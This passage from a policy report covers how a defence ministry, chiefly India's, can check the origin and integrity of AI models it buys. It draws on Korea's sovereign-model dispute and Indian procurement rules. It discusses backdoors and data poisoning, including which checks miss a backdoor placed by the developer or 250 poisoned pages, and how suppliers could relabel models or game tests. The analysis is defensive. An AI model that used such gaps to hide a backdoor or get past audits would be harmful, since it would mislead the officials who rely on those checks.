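| Pair | Raw similarity | After subtracting the averages |
|---|---|---|
| Upstage's Solar and Zhipu's GLM | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| GLM and its known derivative, INTELLECT-3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
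| GLM and Microsoft's Phi, which is unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |

By the raw measure, Microsoft's model looks more like a copy than Upstage's does. Sionic AI concluded that these weights, a tiny fraction of the model, cannot show whether a model was copied. The dispute ended within a week with a public apology and technical verification (Yoo (2026), in *South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions*). Upstage's records did more to clear it than the corrected statistics, which showed only that the accusation had no basis, because the records were evidence of how Upstage had trained the model.

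Critics then turned to two larger companies, SK Telecom and Naver Cloud. They claimed that SK Telecom ran its model with code linked to DeepSeek. Upstage had similarly used Zhipu's code, and both companies replied that such code is separate from the model and that its licences allow free use. The dispute over Naver Cloud concerned weights rather than code. Its model included Alibaba's Qwen vision encoder, the component that turns images into numbers. Outsiders measured a cosine similarity of 99.5 per cent between Naver's encoder and Qwen's, according to AJP's *Korea's indigenous AI model project faces debate over use of open-source components* (2026). This figure is convincing, unlike Ko's, because most of a model's weights scatter around zero and so have no common average to inflate the similarity.

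Naver did not deny using Qwen's encoder, which its technical report had named. The company argued that it had comparable technology of its own, that it had chosen Qwen's for compatibility, and that the encoder was a minor part of the project. AJP reported that the project's guidelines required domestic design and pre-training but did not explicitly rule out external components. The day before the ruling, the ministry was still declining to say whether the guidelines prohibited them.

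On 15 January the ministry dropped Naver Cloud. The ministry required a model trained from start to finish with the team's own design, data and learning process, free of outside licensing limits (The Korea Times, *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*, 2026). Teams could use open-source parts only if they reset the weights, retrained them on their own data and could prove it. Ten outside experts had read the teams' technical reports and training logs. Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said Naver had used the weights as they were and, as far as he knew, had not asked beforehand whether this was allowed. The ministry did not consider Naver's written defence because it arrived after the evaluation had begun (Asia Business Daily, *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria*, 2026).

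On scores alone, the ministry would have eliminated only NC AI, the other team it dropped. It marked Upstage and SK Telecom down for using open-source material but did not disqualify them for it, according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation* (2026). The ministry's distinction between borrowed code and borrowed weights is sensible for a military buyer, because engineers can read code, but a hidden behaviour in an image encoder's weights could pass into every system built on it. The ministry's mistake was to make this distinction clear only after the teams had finished.

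The ministry promised a clearer rule for later rounds. In the second round, in August, outside experts checked each model against a minimum standard of originality (Seo 2026, *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*). That round drew a different complaint, that teams might be training their models to do well on particular benchmarks. Artificial Analysis found no evidence of systematic memorisation, but people in the industry replied that the firm sees only a model's answers, which cannot show how a team trained it (Seo 2026, *과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토…"벤치마크 비중 낮춰야*). The ministry expects to choose two finalists in February 2027 (Lee 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*).

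Naver accepted the ruling without appealing. By June it had published its own vision encoder, which it offered for military use in *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves* (2026). In September a group it leads won a state contract to build a cybersecurity model, beating one led by SK Telecom (The Korea Times, *Naver Cloud consortium to develop sovereign AI model for cybersecurity*, 2026). The rule may have pushed Naver to replace a Chinese component in five months, although Naver had said all along that it could replace it.

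### Four tools against four faults

| | File swapped in transit | Undisclosed base model | Poisoned data | Backdoor placed by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hash and signature** | Catches it, if the ministry has the developer's real key | Misses it: the developer can sign a copy | Misses it | Misses it, but identifies who signed |
| **Bill of materials** | Helps if it lists fingerprints | Catches only honest suppliers; makes a false entry a breach of contract | Finds affected models once somebody discovers the poison | Misses it |
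| **Lineage test** | Catches a wholly different model, not a small edit | Usually catches it; may miss distillation | Misses it | Misses it, but can show that a model inherits from one known to have a backdoor |
| **Recomputed or attested training** | Catches it by comparing the final weights | Catches it at the starting weights | Misses it: an honest rerun learns the poison again | Catches weights edited after training, not a backdoor taught through the data |

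The table's weakest results are for poisoned data. If somebody hides 250 poisoned web pages in the training text, the developer can sign the model, list its data honestly and give the auditor every checkpoint, and all the proofs will still be valid. The developer may not know about the poisoning. Recomputing the run helps in one way, because the developer must keep the exact data, which investigators can search later.

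Against a dishonest developer, the ministry would also have to supply the random numbers that start the training, since some undetectable backdoors hide there.

### Whether to require proof

Requiring proof helps a defence ministry in several ways. Checking a signature reveals a swapped file before anybody loads it. A signed bill of materials makes it harder for a supplier to blame a subcontractor later, because the supplier has signed a statement about each component. A rule that favours Indian models has little effect if the ministry cannot detect a renamed Qwen model. Korea could enforce its own rule because its experts had the technical reports and training logs.

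The most serious weakness of checking a model's origin is that it does not show how the model will behave. A carefully documented model from a trusted Indian firm can still mislabel a truck, and officials who see a complete file may test it less thoroughly. Good paperwork should therefore not be a reason to cut the testing budget. Origin records still help a ministry decide what to examine. If it finds a Chinese encoder inside a Korean or Indian product, it knows which component to check first and can decide that a particular role is too sensitive for it.

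Developers object that disclosure would expose their secrets, and they have been disclosing less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that leading companies' average score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year, and that they were most secretive about training data and computing. Some of their reasons are good. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* explains that training data can contain private information and that details of a method help competitors.

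The ministry also has secrets to protect. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside evaluators need protection as much as model owners do. A list of the ministry's test prompts would reveal to a supplier which triggers the ministry suspects and what its reports look like. Both sides can reduce their exposure by having cleared inspectors read the records at the developer's office and run the ministry's tests on the ministry's machines. Upstage showed its logs and checkpoints without releasing its training code. An American frontier developer is unlikely to allow an Indian buyer the same access, so for a closed model the ministry may get little more than a signature.

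Small firms can fairly complain about cost, although it falls mostly on those that train large models from scratch. The signing software is free. At an assumed $20 a terabyte each month, storing 210 terabytes of checkpoints would cost $4,200 a month, which is small beside a $1 million training run. A start-up that only fine-tunes a public model has far less to store. The ministry can also pay for any recomputation. Upstage, a start-up, was able to answer its accuser within a day because it had kept its records.

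Attestation raises a sovereignty problem because the proof rests on keys that Nvidia or another American company controls. An Indian ministry would be asking a foreign company to vouch for an Indian model. If the chip maker lost control of its keys, or its government forced it to help with a forgery, a false certificate would look genuine. The ministry already trusts these chips to run its models. That is a reasonable basis for accepting their certificates when the supplier is Indian or French, since a deception would need the supplier and the chip maker to work together. It is a much weaker basis when the supplier is also American, because both companies answer to the same government.

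India has another way to check the models it subsidises, which does not involve an American key. The government pays the cloud companies directly, so it can ask them how many chips a developer used and when. These records do not show what the chips computed, but combined with logs and checkpoints, they give a second account of the training run from a company with less reason to lie than the developer.

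### Which proof to ask for now

The ministry should require signed files and a bill of materials for every model, including free ones that its own engineers download. If a developer does not sign its files, the engineers can record the fingerprints of the first copy they test and sign that record. This is inexpensive, and the tools exist.

The ministry should run a lineage test on every model that a supplier describes as domestic, using the weights when it has them. A positive result should lead to questions and a review of the training records, not immediate disqualification, because Ko's mistake shows how convincing a bad statistic can look. The ministry also needs to announce beforehand what counts as domestic. Otherwise, an honest supplier may lose a contract over a component it had declared, as Naver did.

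Training records are worth demanding from developers that take public money or supply the most sensitive systems. KoreaTechDesk reports that the Korean ministry looks for random starting weights and a training process it can trace in full, which is a good minimum. Rerunning parts of a large language model's training is worth doing only if the records look wrong. Attested training is too immature and too dependent on foreign keys to be a condition of purchase, though it can serve as extra evidence.

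The drone's target recogniser deserves the strictest proof and is also the easiest to check. Suppose the supplier trained it on 1.3 million pictures, going through them 100 times, and that learning from a picture takes three times the ten billion operations needed to recognise one:

1.3 × 10⁶ × 100 × 3 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 4 × 10¹⁸ operations

An H200 doing 400 trillion useful operations a second would finish the training in under three hours, for about $6. Even at a tenth of that speed, it would take little more than a day. The ministry can therefore ask for the pictures and the training program and retrain the model from scratch with its own random numbers. It should then put its own copy on the drones, since the supplier cannot have edited weights it never held. The ministry would still need to inspect the pictures and the program.

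## Writing the purchasing rules

Signed files, lineage tests and training records help a ministry only if the contract requires the supplier to provide them. Indian officials buy under a procedure written for tanks and warships, which measures how Indian a product is mainly by the share of its price that stays in India. A free model adds nothing to the price, so a summariser built on a Chinese open-weight model can get the same score as one built on Sarvam 105B.

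### India's acquisition procedure

The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Acquisition Procedure 2020*, or DAP, governs capital purchases, which add lasting equipment, by the three services and HQ IDS. DRDO follows its own purchasing rules. The DAP ranks purchases in five categories, from most to least preferred:

| Category | What the ministry buys | Minimum indigenous content |
|---|---|---|
| **Buy (Indian-IDDM)** | Equipment that an Indian vendor supplies and Indians designed, developed and made | 50% |
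| **Buy (Indian)** | Equipment from an Indian vendor, possibly of foreign design | 60%, or 50% if the design is Indian |
| **Buy and Make (Indian)** | Equipment from an Indian vendor whose foreign partner transfers technology | 50% of the part made in India |
| **Buy (Global – Manufacture in India)** | Foreign equipment, followed by production in India | 50% |
| **Buy (Global)** | Equipment bought outright from any country | None for foreign vendors, 30% for Indian ones |

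Resident Indians must own and control any vendor in the top category, and foreign investors can hold at most 49 per cent. This could exclude a start-up whose engineers and model are Indian but whose money came from American venture funds. Sarvam's early backers included two such funds, Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures, so officials would need to check the company's share register before buying from it in this category.

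On 10 February 2026 the ministry released a draft successor, DAP 2026, according to Outlook Business' *Decoding the Draft Defence Acquisition Policy*. The law firm JSA reports in *Ministry of Defence releases draft Defence Acquisition Procedure 2026* (2026) that the draft drops Buy (Indian), raises the minimum for the top category to 60 per cent and asks foreign vendors in Buy (Global) for 30 per cent. JSA adds that the draft counts a system as Indian-designed only if an Indian entity owns the design documents, source code, system architecture and critical technical data. Pant and Ankit K, writing for the Observer Research Foundation, a Delhi think tank, see a shift from "Made in India" to "Owned by India".

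The draft does not appear to have taken effect. On 10 November, Business Standard's *Buying arms faster* (2026) still described the 2020 procedure as governing purchases.

India's preference for domestic suppliers covers a lot of spending. In October, Defence Secretary Rajesh Kumar Singh told manufacturers to expect $20 billion to $25 billion a year for modernisation over the next decade, with three-quarters reserved for Indian manufacturers. In September, the government said Indian companies would supply nearly all of another $11.6 billion of approved equipment, as Pasricha reported in *India puts domestic industry at heart of new military equipment orders* (2026).

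### Counting indigenous content in a model

Indigenous content (IC) is the share of the price left after subtracting what the vendor spends abroad:

IC = (P − M − S − F) / P

Here P is the contract price before taxes and duties, M is the cost of imported parts, S is payments for foreign services, and F is licence fees and royalties that leave India.

Suppose a firm sells the Army a summariser for $1 million, of which $450,000 pays for servers with Nvidia chips from an Indian distributor. The DAP treats 90 per cent of the value of goods bought through such traders as foreign, so M is $405,000. The rest pays for Indian engineers, unless the firm also has to license a model:

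| Model on the servers | Imported parts | Licence fees paid abroad | IC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian model trained from scratch | $405,000 | $0 | 59.5% |
| Chinese open-weight model, fine-tuned in India | $405,000 | $0 | 59.5% |
| Closed American model | $405,000 | $250,000 | 34.5% |

The American model scores lower only because its developer charges for it. The other two vendors pass the current minimum of 50 per cent but just miss the draft's 60 per cent. Either could reach it by adding $20,000 of Indian consultancy to the bill, which would raise the score to 60.3 per cent without changing the product.

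The ministry's own choices can change the score much more. The DAP excludes from the calculation any equipment the buyer has nominated. If the Army nominated the servers, the first two products would both score 100 per cent even though they run entirely on American chips.

Leaving chips out of the local-content percentage is still sensible for language models, because India makes no substitute and counting them would mostly reward vendors for inflating their bills. But the contract file should list the imported chips and spares separately, so that nobody mistakes 100 per cent local content for independence. The drone is different because the DAP requires chips from Indian factories in applicable equipment, and that rule could cover the drone's processor once the Gujarat plant is running.

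The DAP's checks on design are no better suited to models. A vendor signs an undertaking that an Indian entity owns the design "partly or wholly" and that the design is not licensed from abroad. The form exempts standard software such as operating systems and databases, and has a blank for other exemptions, where a vendor could write "language model". For Indian software, the DAP relies on a certificate from the bidder's statutory auditor, an accountant who can confirm that the firm paid Indian programmers but not where the model's weights came from.

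For the model itself, the ministry would do better to drop the percentage and ask who trained the weights from random starting values, and who can train them again without anyone's permission. An Indian company trained Sarvam 105B and can retrain it. Alibaba trained Qwen, and an Indian vendor that fine-tunes it can adapt it freely but cannot repeat the original training without Alibaba's data. The draft's ownership test would capture this difference if officials read "source code" to include the weights, the training program and the training data.

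### The ETAI framework

In October 2024, General Anil Chauhan, then Chief of Defence Staff, released DRDO's Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI) framework for judging whether a military AI system deserves trust. Its five principles are reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. DRDO's Chandrika Kaushik described it as a way of building resilience into AI systems, according to Asianet Newsable. Companion guidelines cover how developers should validate and verify their products.

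Principles become purchasing rules only when officials attach a measurement to each. For the summariser, reliability could mean missing no more than 5 per cent of the important facts in a set of reports. Security could mean ignoring instructions that an enemy has hidden in a captured document, and transparency could mean linking every sentence to its source. Fairness matters in a headquarters because some units will get a worse service if a model misses twice as many facts in Tamil as in Hindi. Privacy would mean limiting each officer's searches to files that officer is already allowed to open.

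The ministry also has to decide who marks the ETAI tests. If DRDO marked them, it would sometimes be judging its competitors, because it develops its own AI systems and, according to Kaushik, now puts AI into almost every product that has data to analyse. The DAP already allows experts from the Indian Institutes of Technology to check a vendor's claims of Indian design, and they could also mark the ETAI tests whenever a DRDO product is competing.

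The DAP's standard request for proposals includes a certificate on malicious code. A vendor can vouch for code it wrote, but it can't honestly promise that a model trained on web pages has no hidden behaviour. For models, the certificate should list the tests the vendor ran, and the contract should specify who pays if a backdoor is found later.

### India's steps in 2026

India's moves towards home-built military AI in 2026 range from a signed agreement to remarks by unnamed officials. In February Kaushik, a senior official, warned on the record that depending on foreign models was too risky for the armed forces. That opinion carries weight but does not bind any buyer.

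In April Sarvam and other start-ups were in advanced talks with the ministry about a centre of excellence worth ₹300 crore (about $33 million). Business Today's *AI in warfare* (2026) took this from The Economic Times, which cited unnamed sources. The centre would train models on Indian terrain and climate for surveillance, reconnaissance and decision support. Its budget would pay a hundred engineers for about three years at the salaries assumed earlier, leaving nothing for chips.

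The firmest step came on 27 October, when Sarvam signed its five-year memorandum with HQ IDS. Sarvam called it an "umbrella framework" in its announcement, according to Rediff's *India's Defence Gets AI Boost With Sarvam Partnership* (2026). Sarvam is to design, develop and deploy applications for the three services and provide technical support afterwards. IANS adds that Chanakya, the division doing the work, is firewalled from the rest of the company and that the software will run on sovereign infrastructure. Neither report gives a price, quantity or delivery date, or mentions the ₹300 crore centre. A memorandum like this usually does not oblige either side to buy or sell, so each project will probably need its own contract, and HQ IDS can still set the acceptance rules in those contracts.

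On 9 November Business Standard reported the plan to favour domestic models in critical sectors. One unnamed official said it could include asking central and state departments to avoid foreign frontier models and agents completely. The government does not appear to have published an order. If it writes one, it will have to define "foreign" and "frontier". The official's wording could cover an air-gapped American model that Washington cannot switch off, but not a small Chinese model below the frontier. A supplier planning its next two years can rely on the October agreement, but the November remarks only indicate a direction.

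### What other governments ask for

NSPM-11, the US presidential memorandum of June 2026, directs national-security agencies to use several suppliers and keep operational control of their systems. It was issued three months after the Pentagon began removing Claude. American agencies can meet the supplier requirement at home because the country has several leading developers. India doesn't, and its memorandum with Sarvam gives all three armed services the same foundation models. Operational control is easier for India to copy because it depends on holding the model weights and deciding when to update them, whatever the supplier's nationality.

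Britain's defence ministry focuses its rules on its own decisions. Joint Service Publication 936, published in November 2024, requires named senior officers to be responsible for AI and requires more senior approval for riskier projects. India could adopt the same rules at almost no cost. If a tampered model then failed, investigators would know who had accepted it and on what evidence.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires departments that use proprietary software to keep the right to access and test it, and to let outside auditors do the same. The directive does not apply to national-security systems, but the clause suits them well. An Indian vendor would probably accept it. A developer of a leading closed model might allow tests of the installed product but refuse access to its training records.

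### Preference, competition and speed

A strict preference for Indian models would reduce performance slightly in summarising documents and greatly in searching for software flaws. The DAP's ranking can work for both tasks if officials set the required performance before they look at who is bidding. If an Indian model meets that requirement, the purchase stays in the top category. If none does, officials move down the ranking under a waiver that expires after a year, when Indian developers can try again.

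Supporters of a flat ban can reply that waivers become routine and that developers will not invest without guaranteed demand. Both risks are real, so a ban is defensible for summarising, but the case for a waiver is much stronger for flaw-finding.

The draft's 30 per cent minimum for foreign vendors would cause trouble for closed models, whose price is almost all licence fee. To sell a $1 million licence, an American developer would have to add about $430,000 of Indian hosting or support. Some of that might be useful, but much would probably be padding.

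Relying on Sarvam alone has advantages over using several suppliers. Few Indian engineers can train a large model, fewer still have security clearance, and each additional firm with access to classified reports adds a risk of leaks. The draft DAP would also make it easier to start a single-vendor purchase in the top category if the product is at level 6 or above on the nine-point technology readiness scale.

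The drawbacks build up over the five years. Sarvam would face no competition on price, a flaw in its model would affect all three services, and a rival that had never handled military data could not take over quickly. The ministry could limit the damage by paying a second developer to keep a working model running on perhaps a tenth of the summarising work. The draft would help a little by compensating every vendor that passes the trials, even those that do not win the contract.

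*Certification and new releases.* Before 2022 Ukraine took about 11 years on average to acquire a new military capability. It now takes 18 months, and as little as six for small expendable systems, according to figures from the American think tank CSIS cited by Business Standard. Indian planners work from a ten-year plan, a five-year plan and a two-year list that they renew annually. Sarvam replaced the weights of its 105B model after nine months. At that pace, if a trial lasted 18 months, the Army would receive a model two versions old.

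The draft DAP cites advances in AI as a reason to buy faster, according to Janes. One of its new purchasing routes covers projects of up to ₹75 crore (about $8 million), many times the cost of the summariser.

Faster paperwork does not remove the need for testing, so a better way to save time is to separate the parts that change slowly from those that change often. The ministry could certify the machines, access limits and connecting software once, which might take a year, then put each new set of weights through a fixed test lasting about four weeks. The shorter test is more likely to miss a backdoor. The ministry can accept that risk for a summariser that only writes text for an officer to read, but it should not for the drone, where every new recogniser needs the full trial.

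### A checklist for one purchase

The list below is for the Army's patrol-report summariser. The contract would also include the clauses for foreign vendors and the bill of materials.

| What the supplier must show | How a supplier could evade it | What closes the gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Origin:** who trained the starting weights | Rename a foreign open-weight model | Lineage tests against the popular open models, and a look at the training records |
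| **Quality:** at most 60 misses among 1,200 important facts | Train on the test reports, or retake the test until lucky | Officers choose new reports after bids close; two attempts at most |
| **Offline use:** four weeks with no outside connection | Set a licence key to expire after the trial | Run the clocks past the end of the contract |
| **Hidden behaviour:** the same quality on paired prompts | Learn the suspected triggers and train around them | Keep the prompts secret and change some each time |
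| **Same files:** fingerprints match the version that passed | Swap the weights in a later "minor update" | Ministry staff install every update, after the fixed test |
| **Independence:** the Army can repeat the fine-tuning and change models | Have the supplier's engineers do it during the demonstration | Only Army staff touch the machines, before the final payment |

The limit of 60 misses is 5 per cent of 1,200. A model that really misses 4 per cent of facts would pass about 97 per cent of the time, and one that misses 7 per cent would pass less than 1 per cent of the time. A model that misses 6 per cent has roughly an 8 per cent chance of passing each test, but about a one in three chance of passing at least one of five fresh tests, so the rules should state how many attempts a supplier gets. Because errors cluster, the real test would separate good models from bad ones a little less sharply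 than in these calculations.

Relabelling a foreign model is the evasion most worth planning for, because the existing paperwork would not prevent it. A firm could download a Chinese model, fine-tune it on Hindi reports, train it to say it comes from Bengaluru, and list it as standard software in the design undertaking. Its indigenous content would be no lower than an honest rival's, and its auditor could truthfully certify the work done in India. A lineage test would probably expose the relabelling.

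A more careful firm could train a new model on a foreign model's answers, and its training records would then be genuine. The rule should therefore require the supplier to name every model used to generate any of its training data, and treat a false answer as a breach. Banning machine-written training data would be impractical, since Sarvam itself generated some of its training text artificially.

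Buyers inside the armed forces can get round the rules as well. A commander could pay for a foreign model by subscription, which is a running cost. The DAP does not cover running costs, which fall under a separate 2025 manual, according to PIB. In June the defence minister issued new rules letting the services spend more than ₹1.25 lakh crore a year, about $14 billion, on such purchases, according to ANI's *Rajnath Singh Releases DFPDS-2026 for Rs 1.25 Lakh Crore Defence Boost* (2026). Officials could also split a large project into several below the draft's ₹75 crore limit. The checklist should therefore apply to every model that handles military data, whichever budget pays for it.

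The penalties need changing too. If a vendor falsely claims Indian design, the DAP lets the ministry take the vendor's performance guarantee, but only up to the ministry's direct losses. A relabelled model might cause no measurable loss until a war. The contract should set a fixed penalty in advance, large enough that training its own model or declaring a borrowed one costs the vendor less than making a false claim.
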